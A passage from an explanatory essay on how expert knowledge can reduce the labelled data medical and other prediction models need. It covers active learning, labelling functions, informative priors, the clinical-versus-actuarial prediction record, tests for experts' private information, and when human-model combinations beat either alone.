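The weaker belief gives a better estimate than the raw rate in both cases. With 20 patients, even the stronger belief does better whenever the true rate is between about 4% and 22%. So the surgeon can reduce the amount of data the hospital needs without being very accurate, as long as she knows how unsure she is. The same is true of knowledge penalties and expert-drawn networks, which also use belief in place of examples.

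### Letting the model choose what to label

Active learning reduces the number of labels needed but requires a large supply of unlabelled examples. Developers first train a model on a small random set that an expert has labelled. They then use the model to select more examples for the expert to label, usually those with the least certain predictions, and retrain the model on the enlarged set. They repeat this process until the budget runs out.

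In a simple case, letting a model choose which patients a specialist labels greatly reduces the number of labels needed. Suppose a blood test gives a score from 0 to 1, everyone above an unknown cut-off has a disease, and the specialist can always tell from the full record who has it. If she labels n random patients whose scores fall evenly across the range, the nearest labelled patient on each side of the cut-off will be about 1/n away, so finding the cut-off to within 0.01 takes about 100 labels. A model that chooses the patients would start with someone who scored 0.5. If that patient is ill, the cut-off is lower, so the next patient should be at 0.25. Each label halves the remaining range, and after seven labels the range is 1/128, which is less than 0.01. Finding the cut-off to within 0.001 takes about 1,000 labels if the patients are random and about 10 if the model chooses them.

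The search only works if every label is right. Suppose the cut-off is 0.3 and the specialist wrongly labels the first patient healthy. The search then discards every score below 0.5 and ends close to 0.5, even if she makes no further mistakes. If she is wrong one time in ten, the chance of at least one mistake in seven labels is 52%. Asking five specialists about each patient and taking the majority reduces this to about 6% if their mistakes are independent, but it takes 35 labels instead of seven. A wrong label among 100 random ones does less damage, because the labels of patients with similar scores contradict it.

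Mistakes are also more likely in the cases that active learning selects. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* that a system that sends experts uncertain images is in practice sending them the ones they disagree on.

Labelled data often remain in use after the model that selected them has been replaced, which causes a different problem. If the disease turns out to depend on age as well as the score, a later model must be trained on patients with many combinations of the two, and seven people clustered around one cut-off are of little use.

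*Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) tested how reliably active learning beats random selection and how much this depends on the model. The researchers simulated active learning on four collections of text with known labels, using three kinds of model and three selection rules, and averaged ten runs of each experiment. In 75% of the combinations, at least one selection rule beat random selection. But a real project has to pick one rule in advance, and individual rules beat random selection in only 60.9% of cases. When the researchers trained a different model on the selected texts, the figure fell to 37.5%. Active learning did better at tagging the names of people, places and organisations, where it helped fairly consistently even after a change of model, though mostly by less than two points of F1 (a score out of 100 that combines the share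 of tagged names that are correct with the share of all names in the text that are correctly tagged).

A team can't easily check beforehand whether active learning will beat random selection on its own problem. To compare the two, it would have to label a large random sample, which is the expense it wanted to avoid.

### Newer tests of active learning

More recent experiments mostly support this scepticism. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi, 2025) used three sets of everyday images to compare active learning with two other remedies for scarce labels. The first, data augmentation, trains the model on altered copies of the labelled images. In the second, pretraining, the model first learns from other images or from unlabelled ones. Active learning improved average accuracy by 1–4% over random selection, while the other remedies improved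 it by up to 60%. Some active learning methods still slightly improved on the best combination of the other remedies, so Werner and colleagues recommend active learning for the last few percentage points. It also takes a lot of computation, because the developers have to retrain the model after every batch.

In medicine, how active learning compares with random selection depends heavily on how the random selection is done. In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) trained more than 7,500 models to outline organs and other structures in four sets of 3D scans. Every active learning method beat plain random selection, which often picks empty regions because most of a scan is background. But when the researchers ensured that a certain share of the random regions contained a structure of interest, no active learning method reliably did better. Advice that any radiologist could give, to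 look where the organs are, therefore helped about as much as the algorithms did.

The study also shows that the number of labels can be a misleading measure of effort, because labelling background takes almost no work while tracing several organs takes a lot. The best active learning method overall selects regions where the model's predictions are most uncertain, and it probably also requires the most labelling work.

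Researchers still disagree about whether better selection methods can change this. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) builds on the same framework and, as its title indicates, presents a method meant to beat random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), judging by its title, takes the opposite position for the human preference data used to tune language models.

Claims of large savings often rest on a comparison with a baseline that is easy to beat. *When uncertainty guides learning*, a 2026 study of kidney scans, reports that its method reached a test accuracy of 99.71% with 2,000 labelled images, 77.1% fewer than the full training set of 8,716. If 2,000 random images would have done nearly as well, the method's selection of images explains little of that saving. A comparison with random selection is more useful. *SmartHisto*, which selects regions of tissue images for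 pathologists to label, reached its target quality with 53 labelled regions, whereas random selection needed 60, so the saving was real but modest.

### Rules that produce labels

Labelling functions, short programs that either label an example or abstain, are meant to save expert hours. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, give one for finding passages in medical papers that say a chemical causes a disease. If the word "causes" stands between the two names, the function returns yes when the chemical comes first and no when the disease comes first. Otherwise it abstains. Experts write a few dozen of these rules, and a computer applies them to thousands of passages. This uses more examples than labelling by hand, and many of the labels are wrong.

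Snorkel, the system in the paper, estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree, without knowing any correct answers. In a simplified example, three yes/no functions, A, B and C, make their mistakes independently. Each is better than chance, and as accurate when the right answer is yes as when it is no. Each function's score is 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. For any two functions, 2 × agreement − 1 equals the product of their scores. If A and B agree on 74% of passages, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The square of A's score is therefore 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so its score is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives accuracies of 80% for B and 70% for C.

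Two functions built on the same mistaken idea would often agree and so look accurate, much as MYCIN's certainties rose too high when two rules relied on the same evidence. Snorkel estimates which functions depend on each other in this way. It then combines the functions' answers into a probability for each passage and trains an ordinary model on these probabilities. That model can learn to use clues that none of the functions include.

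In a user study, biomedical researchers learned to use Snorkel in one day, with 4.5 hours of instruction and 2.5 hours of writing functions to find married couples in news articles. Models trained using their functions had an average F1 of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for models trained on seven hours' worth of hand labels. Eight participants matched or beat the models trained on hand labels.

This was an encouraging result for beginners, but it's weak evidence about saving experts' time. The hand labels came from crowd workers, who took an average of 10 seconds each, and recognising a married couple takes no biomedical training. All the participants could program, which many doctors can't. Their scores varied widely, from 12.0 to 48.7. The best was below the 54.2 reached on the same task both by Snorkel's developers, using their own functions, and by a model trained on the full set of hand labels.

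Since then, researchers have asked how many correct labels it takes to make the functions unnecessary. An earlier critique had found that 50 could be enough on many standard tests. In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) confirmed that the older tests required few labels, fewer than 200 on four of the six, but argued that those tests were too easy. On two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types and product reviews into 31, it took more than 1,000 correct labels to match the functions.

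Two of their results concern expert knowledge. In one task, finding unfair terms in online contracts, a law graduate student wrote the functions. With 200 correct labels, a model that had also learned from the functions reached an F1 of about 58, against 35 for a model that had only the labels. In the other task, finding relations between chemicals and proteins, the researchers revised an existing set of functions after consulting a doctoral student in neuroscience. The number of correct labels needed to match the functions rose from about 800 to 1,600, although the improvement was smaller in accuracy than in F1. Good functions can therefore replace many labels when a task needs specialised knowledge. Whether they save time depends on how long they take to write, and someone still has to label enough cases to test the model.

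### 500 expert labels for 100,000 crowd labels

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025), a post on Google's research site, describes a way to train language models to recognise adverts that break the company's policies. A language model first sorts a large number of adverts into classes, such as clickbait and harmless. Software then groups similar adverts within each class, finds pairs of nearly identical adverts with different labels where the groups overlap, and sends these pairs to experts. The developers use some of the experts' answers to retrain the model and the rest to test it, then repeat the process.

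They tried this with two small models on two tasks. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, which measures how well the model agrees with experts on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Model size (parameters) and task | About 100,000 crowd labels | Under 500 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 billion, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |
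| 1.8 billion, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The larger model improved considerably with less than a hundredth of the labels. The smaller one performed about as well as before, which is still a large saving in labels. The factor of 10,000 in the post's title refers to bigger models in production, for which the post gives no scores.

This result can't all be credited to how the adverts were selected, because label quality and the mix of adverts also differed. The experts agreed with one another much better (0.81 and 0.78) than the crowd agreed with the experts (0.59 and 0.41), and Krause and Chang say that the method reliably beats crowd labels only when expert agreement is above about 0.8. About 40% of the adverts in the experts' data broke policy, compared with about 5% in the crowd's. Separating these effects would require further comparisons, such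 as one using 500 random adverts labelled by experts. The test probably favoured the new method too, because its adverts came from the same selection of difficult cases as the experts' training adverts.

The count of "under 500" also leaves out 150 to 250 adverts that experts labelled for testing. Pairs of experts rated each training example. If they did the same for the test examples, the easier task took about 1,300 expert judgements. That is still far fewer than 100,000, but an expert's hour usually costs more than a crowd worker's, and the post doesn't report hours or costs. The figures also come from the company that developed the method, and advertising safety isn't a critical application, since wrongly approving a clickbait advert is much less serious than missing a tumour.

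Kim and colleagues' study is closer to a critical application and looks at experts' time directly. Two ophthalmologists at the National Medical Center in Seoul labelled signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The researchers expanded the labelled set from 81 to 481 images in eight rounds and compared four ways of choosing the 50 images to add in each round. Random selection worked best at the start, when the model was too poor for its uncertainty to be a useful guide. By the seventh round, a method that combined uncertainty with variety worked best, although the model trained this way still found only 41% of the lesions. After the eighth round, the choice of method made no difference because the doctors had labelled every available image.

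The doctors could also correct the model's suggested labels instead of starting from a blank image. On 36 paired images, this made no significant difference to labelling time (p = 0.52), though with only two doctors and so few images, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The doctors did confirm significantly more lesions with the suggestions (p = 0.0058), mostly microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are easy to miss. The suggestions may therefore have improved the labels, but only if the extra lesions are real, and a doctor may accept a suggested lesion too readily.

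### Does the saving still have to come from a person?

Holzinger pointed to the help of Foldit's players in protein folding. In 2020, AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, predicted the structures of most of the proteins in a blind international contest with an accuracy close to that of laboratory experiments. It hasn't answered every question about how proteins fold and move, but it has largely automated the task in Holzinger's example, with no player to guide the search.

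AlphaFold learned from a public archive of more than 100,000 structures, which laboratory scientists had worked out over several decades, and from large databases of related protein sequences, so it didn't succeed by needing less data than the players. Its designers also built knowledge of molecular geometry into the network. People were still essential, but they contributed before anyone asked for the shape of a particular protein. This weakens Holzinger's claim that the search needs human intuition. It weakens his point about rare diseases much less, because no comparable archive exists for CADASIL and the same physics doesn't determine how each hospital's patients will fare.

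TabPFN is meant to reduce the number of examples needed where no such archive exists. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a pretrained model for small tables, such as a spreadsheet with one row per patient. Its developers trained it on artificial tables generated from many possible relationships between columns. It makes predictions for a new table in one pass, without retraining.

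TabPFN uses a prior as the surgeon does, but its prior covers the processes that could have produced the table rather than possible complication rates. Its predictions approximate an average over these processes, with more weight on those that were plausible beforehand and fit the data well. *From keypoints to classifications*, which uses TabPFN to screen people for poor head posture, describes it as more accurate than classical methods based on decision trees. However, the title of a 2026 comparison, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, contradicts any general claim of superiority for clinical predictions.

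TabPFN doesn't need a specialist to supply a prior for each new problem, because its training on artificial tables prepares it for tables in general. But those tables contain no facts about pneumonia, so given the records from the pneumonia project, it would probably predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

Language models can supply some of the missing medical knowledge. In *AutoElicit* (2024), a language model stands in for a domain expert by proposing prior distributions for a predictive model, which then learns from the available cases. The method improved predictions when there were few labelled examples, including predictions of urinary tract infections on a private data set. Developers can also inspect the priors before using them, whereas the language model's assumptions would be much harder to inspect if it made the predictions directly.

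Adding guidance from real experts improved the accuracy further, which suggests that the language model didn't already have all the knowledge the experts could contribute. The experts could give this guidance in ordinary language, without choosing the parameters of a distribution, so the method may save expert hours as well as examples.

Such priors can mislead in two ways. If a language model has read published results from patients who are also in the training data, combining its prior with that data counts those patients twice and makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The published patients may also differ from the local ones. In the surgeon's example, a language model could easily find a published complication rate of 10%, but the surgeon might know that the hospital has recently started to accept sicker patients. Even without knowing the new rate, she could tell the developers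 to give the published figure the weight of 10 patients instead of 50. If the true rate is 25%, the estimate would then come within two percentage points of it after 65 patients instead of 325.

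## What an expert knows about the case that the model does not

A surgeon who knows that her hospital has started to accept sicker patients can adjust a model's predictions for all of them. An expert may also know something about a single patient that should change the decision for that patient alone. Such information is probably the best reason for putting a doctor between the model and the decision, because even a better algorithm can't account for a fact that its inputs neither contain nor imply.

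Whether information is private to the expert depends on the model's inputs as well as on what the expert knows. If a patient tells his doctor that he takes blood thinners, that fact stops being private once the hospital adds medication lists to the model's inputs, even though the doctor's knowledge has not changed.

A doctor can also disagree with a model about how to weigh facts that are already among its inputs. She may find a heart rate of 120 more alarming in an old patient than the model's weights imply. This is skill in weighing evidence, which an algorithm can in principle learn from enough past cases. Skill and private information call for different remedies, but an observer can't easily tell them apart, because either way the doctor overrides the model and admits the patient. If she weighs the shared facts better than the model does, the developers should improve the model. But if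 she has private information and weighs facts badly, the hospital needs a way to use her information without relying on how she weighs it.

### The broken leg

The standard example of private information comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In the version in the encyclopaedia article *Paul Meehl*, a formula gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. She should obviously ignore the formula, because the fact is certain, everyone can see what it implies, and it is so rare that the formula's developers would have had almost no cases to estimate its weight from.

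The example also helps answer an older objection to formulas. In the 1940s, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. But if the broken home is all anyone knows about him, 80% is the best available estimate. Allport's objection holds only when somebody knows something else about the boy that bears on whether he will reoffend.

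Most facts that make a case feel special do not justify overriding the formula. Suppose the formula gives 1,000 people a 90% chance of going to the cinema, and 900 of them go. Of the 100 who don't, ten have broken legs. A clinician who overrides the formula only for those ten raises the number of correct predictions from 900 to 910. If she also overrides it for 50 people who seem tired or distracted, though this doesn't affect whether they go, she will correct about five more errors but spoil about 45 correct predictions. That leaves her with about 870, fewer than the formula's 900. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes the same pattern in real clinicians, who found too many exceptions when they were free to depart from a formula and spoiled more predictions than they corrected.

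### The record against unaided judgement

In a 1996 review, Grove and Meehl distinguish two ways of making a prediction. The formal method derives a probability from an equation, a graph or an actuarial table. In the informal method, a person reaches a conclusion "in the head". The earliest comparison of the two that they know of, from 1928, concerned prisoners on parole in Illinois. The formula counted how many of 21 factors were favourable. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, whereas the count gave a prediction for every prisoner.

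Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinicians with formulas. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. The meta-analysis *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and clinicians in 6–16%. In Grove and Meehl's earlier count of the same studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly tied and eight favoured the clinician. Grove's *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) concludes that Meehl's early reading of the evidence has stood up.

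Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even simple formulas can predict better than experts. An improper linear model adds up the relevant factors without estimating the best weight for each. Someone picks the factors, decides whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, puts them on a common scale and weights them equally. These models did better partly because a formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while a person's answer also depends on how tired she is or what the last patient had. The experts' knowledge was still valuable, since they knew which factors to include and the direction of each one's effect.

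Research comparing experts with statistical formulas is mainly about weighing evidence. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout summarize it as a rule that, in problems of social prediction, a formula using the same evidence as an expert is at least as reliable, and usually more so. The rule doesn't cover a doctor who knows something about the patient that the formula doesn't use.

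The eight exceptions offer her some support. Grove and Meehl attributed them to a combination of chance and the clinicians having received more data than the formulas. But extra data didn't always help. In the 2000 meta-analysis, clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included an interview, which is where one would expect them to get private information. Interviews probably also give clinicians vivid impressions that have little to do with the outcome.

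### When intuition deserves trust

A nurse who expects a patient to get worse but can't say why may be responding to his skin colour, which no monitor records, or her expectation may have no basis. Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied how firefighters and nurses get difficult decisions right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where they disagreed, but largely agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

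Experienced firefighters and neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions fairly well. The nurses sometimes notice an infection before blood tests can detect it. People who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts don't meet the conditions, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel equally sure whether or not the conditions are met.

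Even prompt feedback can mislead. One example is the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was known for foreseeing typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected the people in whom he predicted the disease, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

An emergency doctor meets the conditions for only some of her judgements. If she thinks a patient is about to collapse, she finds out within hours whether she was right. If she wrongly sends someone home, he may go to a different hospital, and she never hears about it. If she admits someone who didn't need a bed, he goes home well two days later, which looks like a success. So her intuition deserves more weight about the next hour than about the next month. But these conditions are about how people learn in general, and a hospital would rather know whether its own doctors'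 judgements contain information that its model lacks.

### Swapping the doctors' decisions

Comparing the doctors' accuracy with the model's doesn't answer that question. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a simple example. Suppose an outcome depends on a recorded quantity X and an unrecorded quantity U. The expert can observe both, but she notes only whether each is high or low, and her predictions include some random error. A model that uses the exact value of X can easily be more accurate than she is, but her predictions still contain information about U that no model using only X can provide.

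Their test therefore asks whether the expert's judgement still helps to predict the outcome once the model's inputs are known. If Y is the outcome and Ŷ the expert's prediction, the hypothesis that she adds nothing is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that among cases with the same X, her predictions and the outcomes are unrelated. The procedure is as follows.

1. Pair patients whose model inputs are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
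2. For each pair, toss a coin. If it comes up heads, swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients.
3. Count the wrong decisions in the resulting data set.
4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and compare the counts with the doctors' actual number of errors.

If the doctors have no private information, swapping their decisions between identical-looking patients should not systematically change the number of errors. If nearly every swapped data set contains more errors than the real one, the doctors must have been able to tell those patients apart.

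The evidence comes from pairs in which the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two turned out to need a bed. This excludes many pairs, because a swap changes nothing if the doctors admitted both patients, and it leaves the number of errors the same if both patients had the same outcome.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. The standard aid for deciding whom to admit is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting. Medication isn't one of them, although blood thinners can make bleeding much more dangerous. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or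 died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or was back in hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these bad outcomes.

Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the inputs, those 44 pairs should have split roughly evenly, and the chance of a split at least this favourable to the doctors would have been less than one in ten billion. So the doctors were distinguishing between patients whose nine inputs were the same.

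They were not clearly better than the score, though. The table compares their decisions with a rule that admits everyone above a given score.

| Rule | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
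| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Alur and colleagues call the score "arguably" more accurate. The qualification matters because, for every 1,000 patients, admitting those with a score above 1 would avoid about 50 of the doctors' unnecessary admissions but miss about four more patients in danger. The percentages are rounded, so the number of extra misses could be anywhere from almost none to about eight. A cut-off of 7 gives the highest accuracy but would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed care.

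The test assumes that the doctors' decisions don't affect the outcomes, but here they might. An admitted patient may have an urgent procedure, which counts as a bad outcome, while a similar patient sent home may stop bleeding without treatment and never appear in the figures. That would make the doctors look better informed than they were. A specialist, not the emergency doctor, decided on procedures, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

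The score also sorts laboratory values into bands, so a doctor could pass the test by reading the exact haemoglobin value. Alur and colleagues found similar results with other definitions of the inputs. Even so, passing the test shows only that the doctors know something beyond those inputs. A model with access to the whole medical record might capture much of that knowledge.

### Patients the models cannot tell apart

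Pairing works when there are nine simple inputs, but no two X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore replace the pairs with larger groups. They start from a class of models, such as all the networks a hospital could realistically use. A group of patients is indistinguishable if, within it, every model's predictions are almost unrelated to the outcome, meaning that the covariance between the two (how far they rise and fall together) is no larger than a small number α.

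Once the developers have divided the patients into such groups, they fit a simple formula in each one that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement. If her judgement is uninformative in some group, its weight there comes out as zero and the formula ignores it. Alur and colleagues prove that within each group, the resulting squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least

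4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α

For example, suppose half the patients in a group have a collapsed lung and no model can distinguish them from the rest. The best a model can do is predict 50% for everyone, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A radiologist correctly classifies 70% of the sick and 70% of the healthy. The covariance between her answer and the truth is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, so with α at zero the guaranteed gain is 0.04. Predicting 70% when she answers yes and 30% when she answers no achieves this gain, reducing the error to 0.21.

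They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight models from a public competition's leaderboard. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The majority vote of five radiologists served as the correct answer, and three other radiologists did the same task for comparison with the models. Across all 500 images, these three radiologists and the models did about equally well. But in 148 cases, nearly 30%, all eight models answered yes. In this group, 106 patients had the condition and 42 did not, and the published rates imply the following counts.

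| Reader | Sick patients found, of 106 | Healthy patients cleared, of 42 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 71.6% |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 72.3% |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 65.5% |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 72.3% |

Alur and colleagues conclude that human judgement can improve predictions in this group, and all three radiologists had a higher correlation than every model. That is a low bar, because a model that gives everyone the same answer has a correlation of zero. Two radiologists each classified one more patient correctly than the models did, and the third classified nine fewer. A hospital that let radiologist 1 overrule the models would clear 18 healthy patients but miss 17 sick ones, which would do more harm than good if a miss is worse than a false alarm.

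The expert's answers are more useful as evidence than as final diagnoses. In this group, 72% of patients have the condition. Among the patients for whom she answers yes, 79% have it, and among those for whom she answers no, 49% do. Her "no" is therefore a good reason to order another test, but not to send the patient home.

Also, the radiologists probably had no private information, since they saw only the X-ray, as the models did. They must have been reading the image in a way these eight models had not learned, and a better model might learn it. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate private information from a better reading of the image unless the class of models is very broad. They regard the result as a lower bound, because a doctor at the bedside would know more than the image shows. However, other radiologists supplied the correct answers, so any habit that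 radiologists share would count in the three readers' favour. Alur and colleagues found similar results for two of the four other conditions, and had too few cases to be sure about the remaining two.

A lower-stakes experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating private information. People looked at photographs of groups who had tried an escape room and guessed which groups had got out. The algorithm used 33 features taken from each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, against 67.3% for the best group of human guessers. The researchers built it so that, among photographs with similar predicted chances of escape, no small decision tree could substantially improve on its predictions. Within each of those sets, people's guesses were still related to the outcome, so they presumably saw something in the photographs that the 33 features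 left out.

### Asking only for the adjustment

If a person has private information but is worse than the model at weighing everything else, the obvious solution is to ask her for only that information. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) compare this approach with the usual one of asking for a direct forecast of the outcome. They ask people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that they have and the algorithm doesn't use. In both cases, the answer becomes another input to the algorithm.

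Suppose a model predicts 100 emergency admissions tomorrow from the season, the weekday and the weather. The manager on duty knows that a neighbouring emergency department is about to close for repairs, which should bring in about 20 more patients. If she forecasts total admissions herself, she also has to estimate the effects of the season and the weather, and she will get them slightly wrong in a different way each day. The difference between her forecast and the model's 100 then includes both the effect of the closure and her random error, and the algorithm can't separate the two. If she gives only the adjustment for the closure, her answer doesn't include errors about the season and the weather.

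The size of the benefit depends on where her random errors occur. In the table, private information typically shifts the number of admissions by 10 patients in either direction, so the algorithm alone has a typical error of 10. The errors are independent, and the algorithm gives her answers the best possible weight.

| Her typical error about public facts | Her typical error about private facts | Final error with a direct forecast | Final error with an adjustment |
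|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 5 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 15 | 9.0 | 8.3 |

A perfectly consistent person would do equally well whether asked for a forecast or an adjustment, because subtracting the model's forecast from hers would give the adjustment. The advantage of asking for an adjustment grows as she becomes less consistent about public facts and shrinks as she becomes less consistent about private ones. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong prove these relationships in their models, and their experiments supported them. The experiments' weakness is that the participants were students and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A doctor has much more practice at forecasting, which might make her more consistent, but she also has firmer habits about how to answer.

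The adjustment question also assumes that people know what the model has already used. If the manager doesn't realise that the model includes the weather, she will add patients to its prediction when ice is forecast, counting the ice twice.

### Information and its use

Without help, people don't seem to make this separation. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes an online experiment in which participants predicted the demand for 20 products while able to see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and the weights stayed much the same whether or not they had valuable private information.

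Suppose the admissions manager's own forecast is 120 on both Monday and Tuesday, and the model's is 100. On Monday her forecast is right because she knows about the closure. On Tuesday she has no special knowledge, and her higher forecast is just noise. If she splits the difference, she will predict 110 on both days, too low on Monday and too high on Tuesday. In the experiment, this habit raised prediction error by 20–61%. Telling participants which features the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, reduced the error by 25%. In a further experiment, steering people towards using only their private information when they departed from the algorithm reduced it by 34%. Predicting product sales isn't a critical application, but the first remedy is simple enough that a hospital could reasonably try it.

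Professionals make a related mistake. In a study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), radiologists who received a model's predictions gave its information too little weight relative to their own and didn't allow for the overlap between the two. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray raises this to 50%. The model uses the same X-ray and also gives 50%. If she treats its answer as independent evidence of the same strength, she arrives at 90%, although the model's answer added no new information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this correlation neglect. In that framework, the effect of advice depends partly on how much information the advice adds to what the person already has.

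A doctor can pass the swapping test and still make worse decisions with a model than the model makes alone, because the test detects information in her judgements but does not measure the errors that come with it. Direct evidence on how well doctor and model perform together is scarce in some fields where it would be most useful. A 2024 letter to *Annals of Surgery Open* by Smith, Gwilym and colleagues discusses a systematic review of studies that combined surgeons' own estimates of risk with a risk model's. The review found two such studies besides the reviewers' own. A hospital that wants its surgeons to adjust a risk score would therefore have to check for itself whether the adjustments help, by recording the score before and after each one and comparing both with what happened to the patients.

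## When a person and a model together beat the better of the two

A surgeon who adjusts a risk score may predict better than she would without it but worse than the score would alone. Whether the combination counts as an improvement depends on whether it is compared with the surgeon alone or the score alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguish two standards. Augmentation means that a person and a model together perform better than the person alone. Synergy means that they perform better than the person alone and better than the model alone. If H, M and C stand for the performance of the human, the model and the combination on the same task, then

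augmentation: C > H

synergy: C > max(H, M)

### Choosing the baseline

Augmentation is the right standard for deciding whether to give a model to a person who will make the decision anyway, as she must wherever law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If either the person or the model could do the job alone, the right standard for deciding whether to involve both is synergy.

Augmentation, where a person does better with the model than alone, is much easier to achieve than beating the better of the two. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that many studies achieved it mainly because the model was more accurate than the people it advised. Those people could have improved just by copying the model's answers, so it is unclear why they should be involved unless a law or ethical principle requires it.

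Measuring how the model performs alone is useful even where the law requires a human decision. Suppose a doctor decides correctly for 80 patients in 100 without the model and 83 with it, while the model alone decides correctly for 85. The hospital has a good reason to give her the model, but keeping her in charge means two fewer correct decisions in every 100 than the model would make alone. That may be acceptable in exchange for having someone who can answer for the decision, or it may be a reason to look for a better way to combine her judgement with the model's.

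### One hundred cases

Suppose a doctor and a model both say whether each of 100 patients needs a hospital bed, with these results.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 70 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 15 | 5 |

Alone, the doctor is right about 80 patients and the model about 85. They give the same answer for 75 patients. Five of those answers are wrong, but nothing alerts anyone to them. They disagree about the other 25, and since the question is yes or no, one of them must be right each time. If q is the share of disagreements that they settle correctly, and they keep every answer on which they agree, the combination gets

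70 + 25q

patients right. It beats the model's 85 only if q is above 0.6, and it can never exceed 95.

If the doctor always follows the model, q is 0.6 and the score is 85. If she always follows her own judgement, q is 0.4 and the score is 80. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, the score averages 82.5, which counts as augmentation because it is higher than her score alone. Synergy requires a score above 85, and to reach it someone has to be able to tell who is right when they disagree.

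Their errors also have to differ. In the table below, the doctor stays at 80 and the model at 85, but how often they are wrong about the same patients varies.

| Both right | Only doctor right | Only model right | Both wrong | Share of disagreements to settle correctly to beat 85 | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 15 | 20 | 0 | More than 57% | 100 |
| 70 | 10 | 15 | 5 | More than 60% | 95 |
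| 75 | 5 | 10 | 10 | More than 67% | 90 |
| 80 | 0 | 5 | 15 | Impossible | 85 |

In the last row, the doctor is never right when the model is wrong, so the hospital gains nothing by consulting her, although she is as accurate as before. A doctor who looks at the same X-ray as the model is probably closer to this case than one who has also talked to the patient. Information the model lacks is valuable because it makes her err on different patients than the model does.

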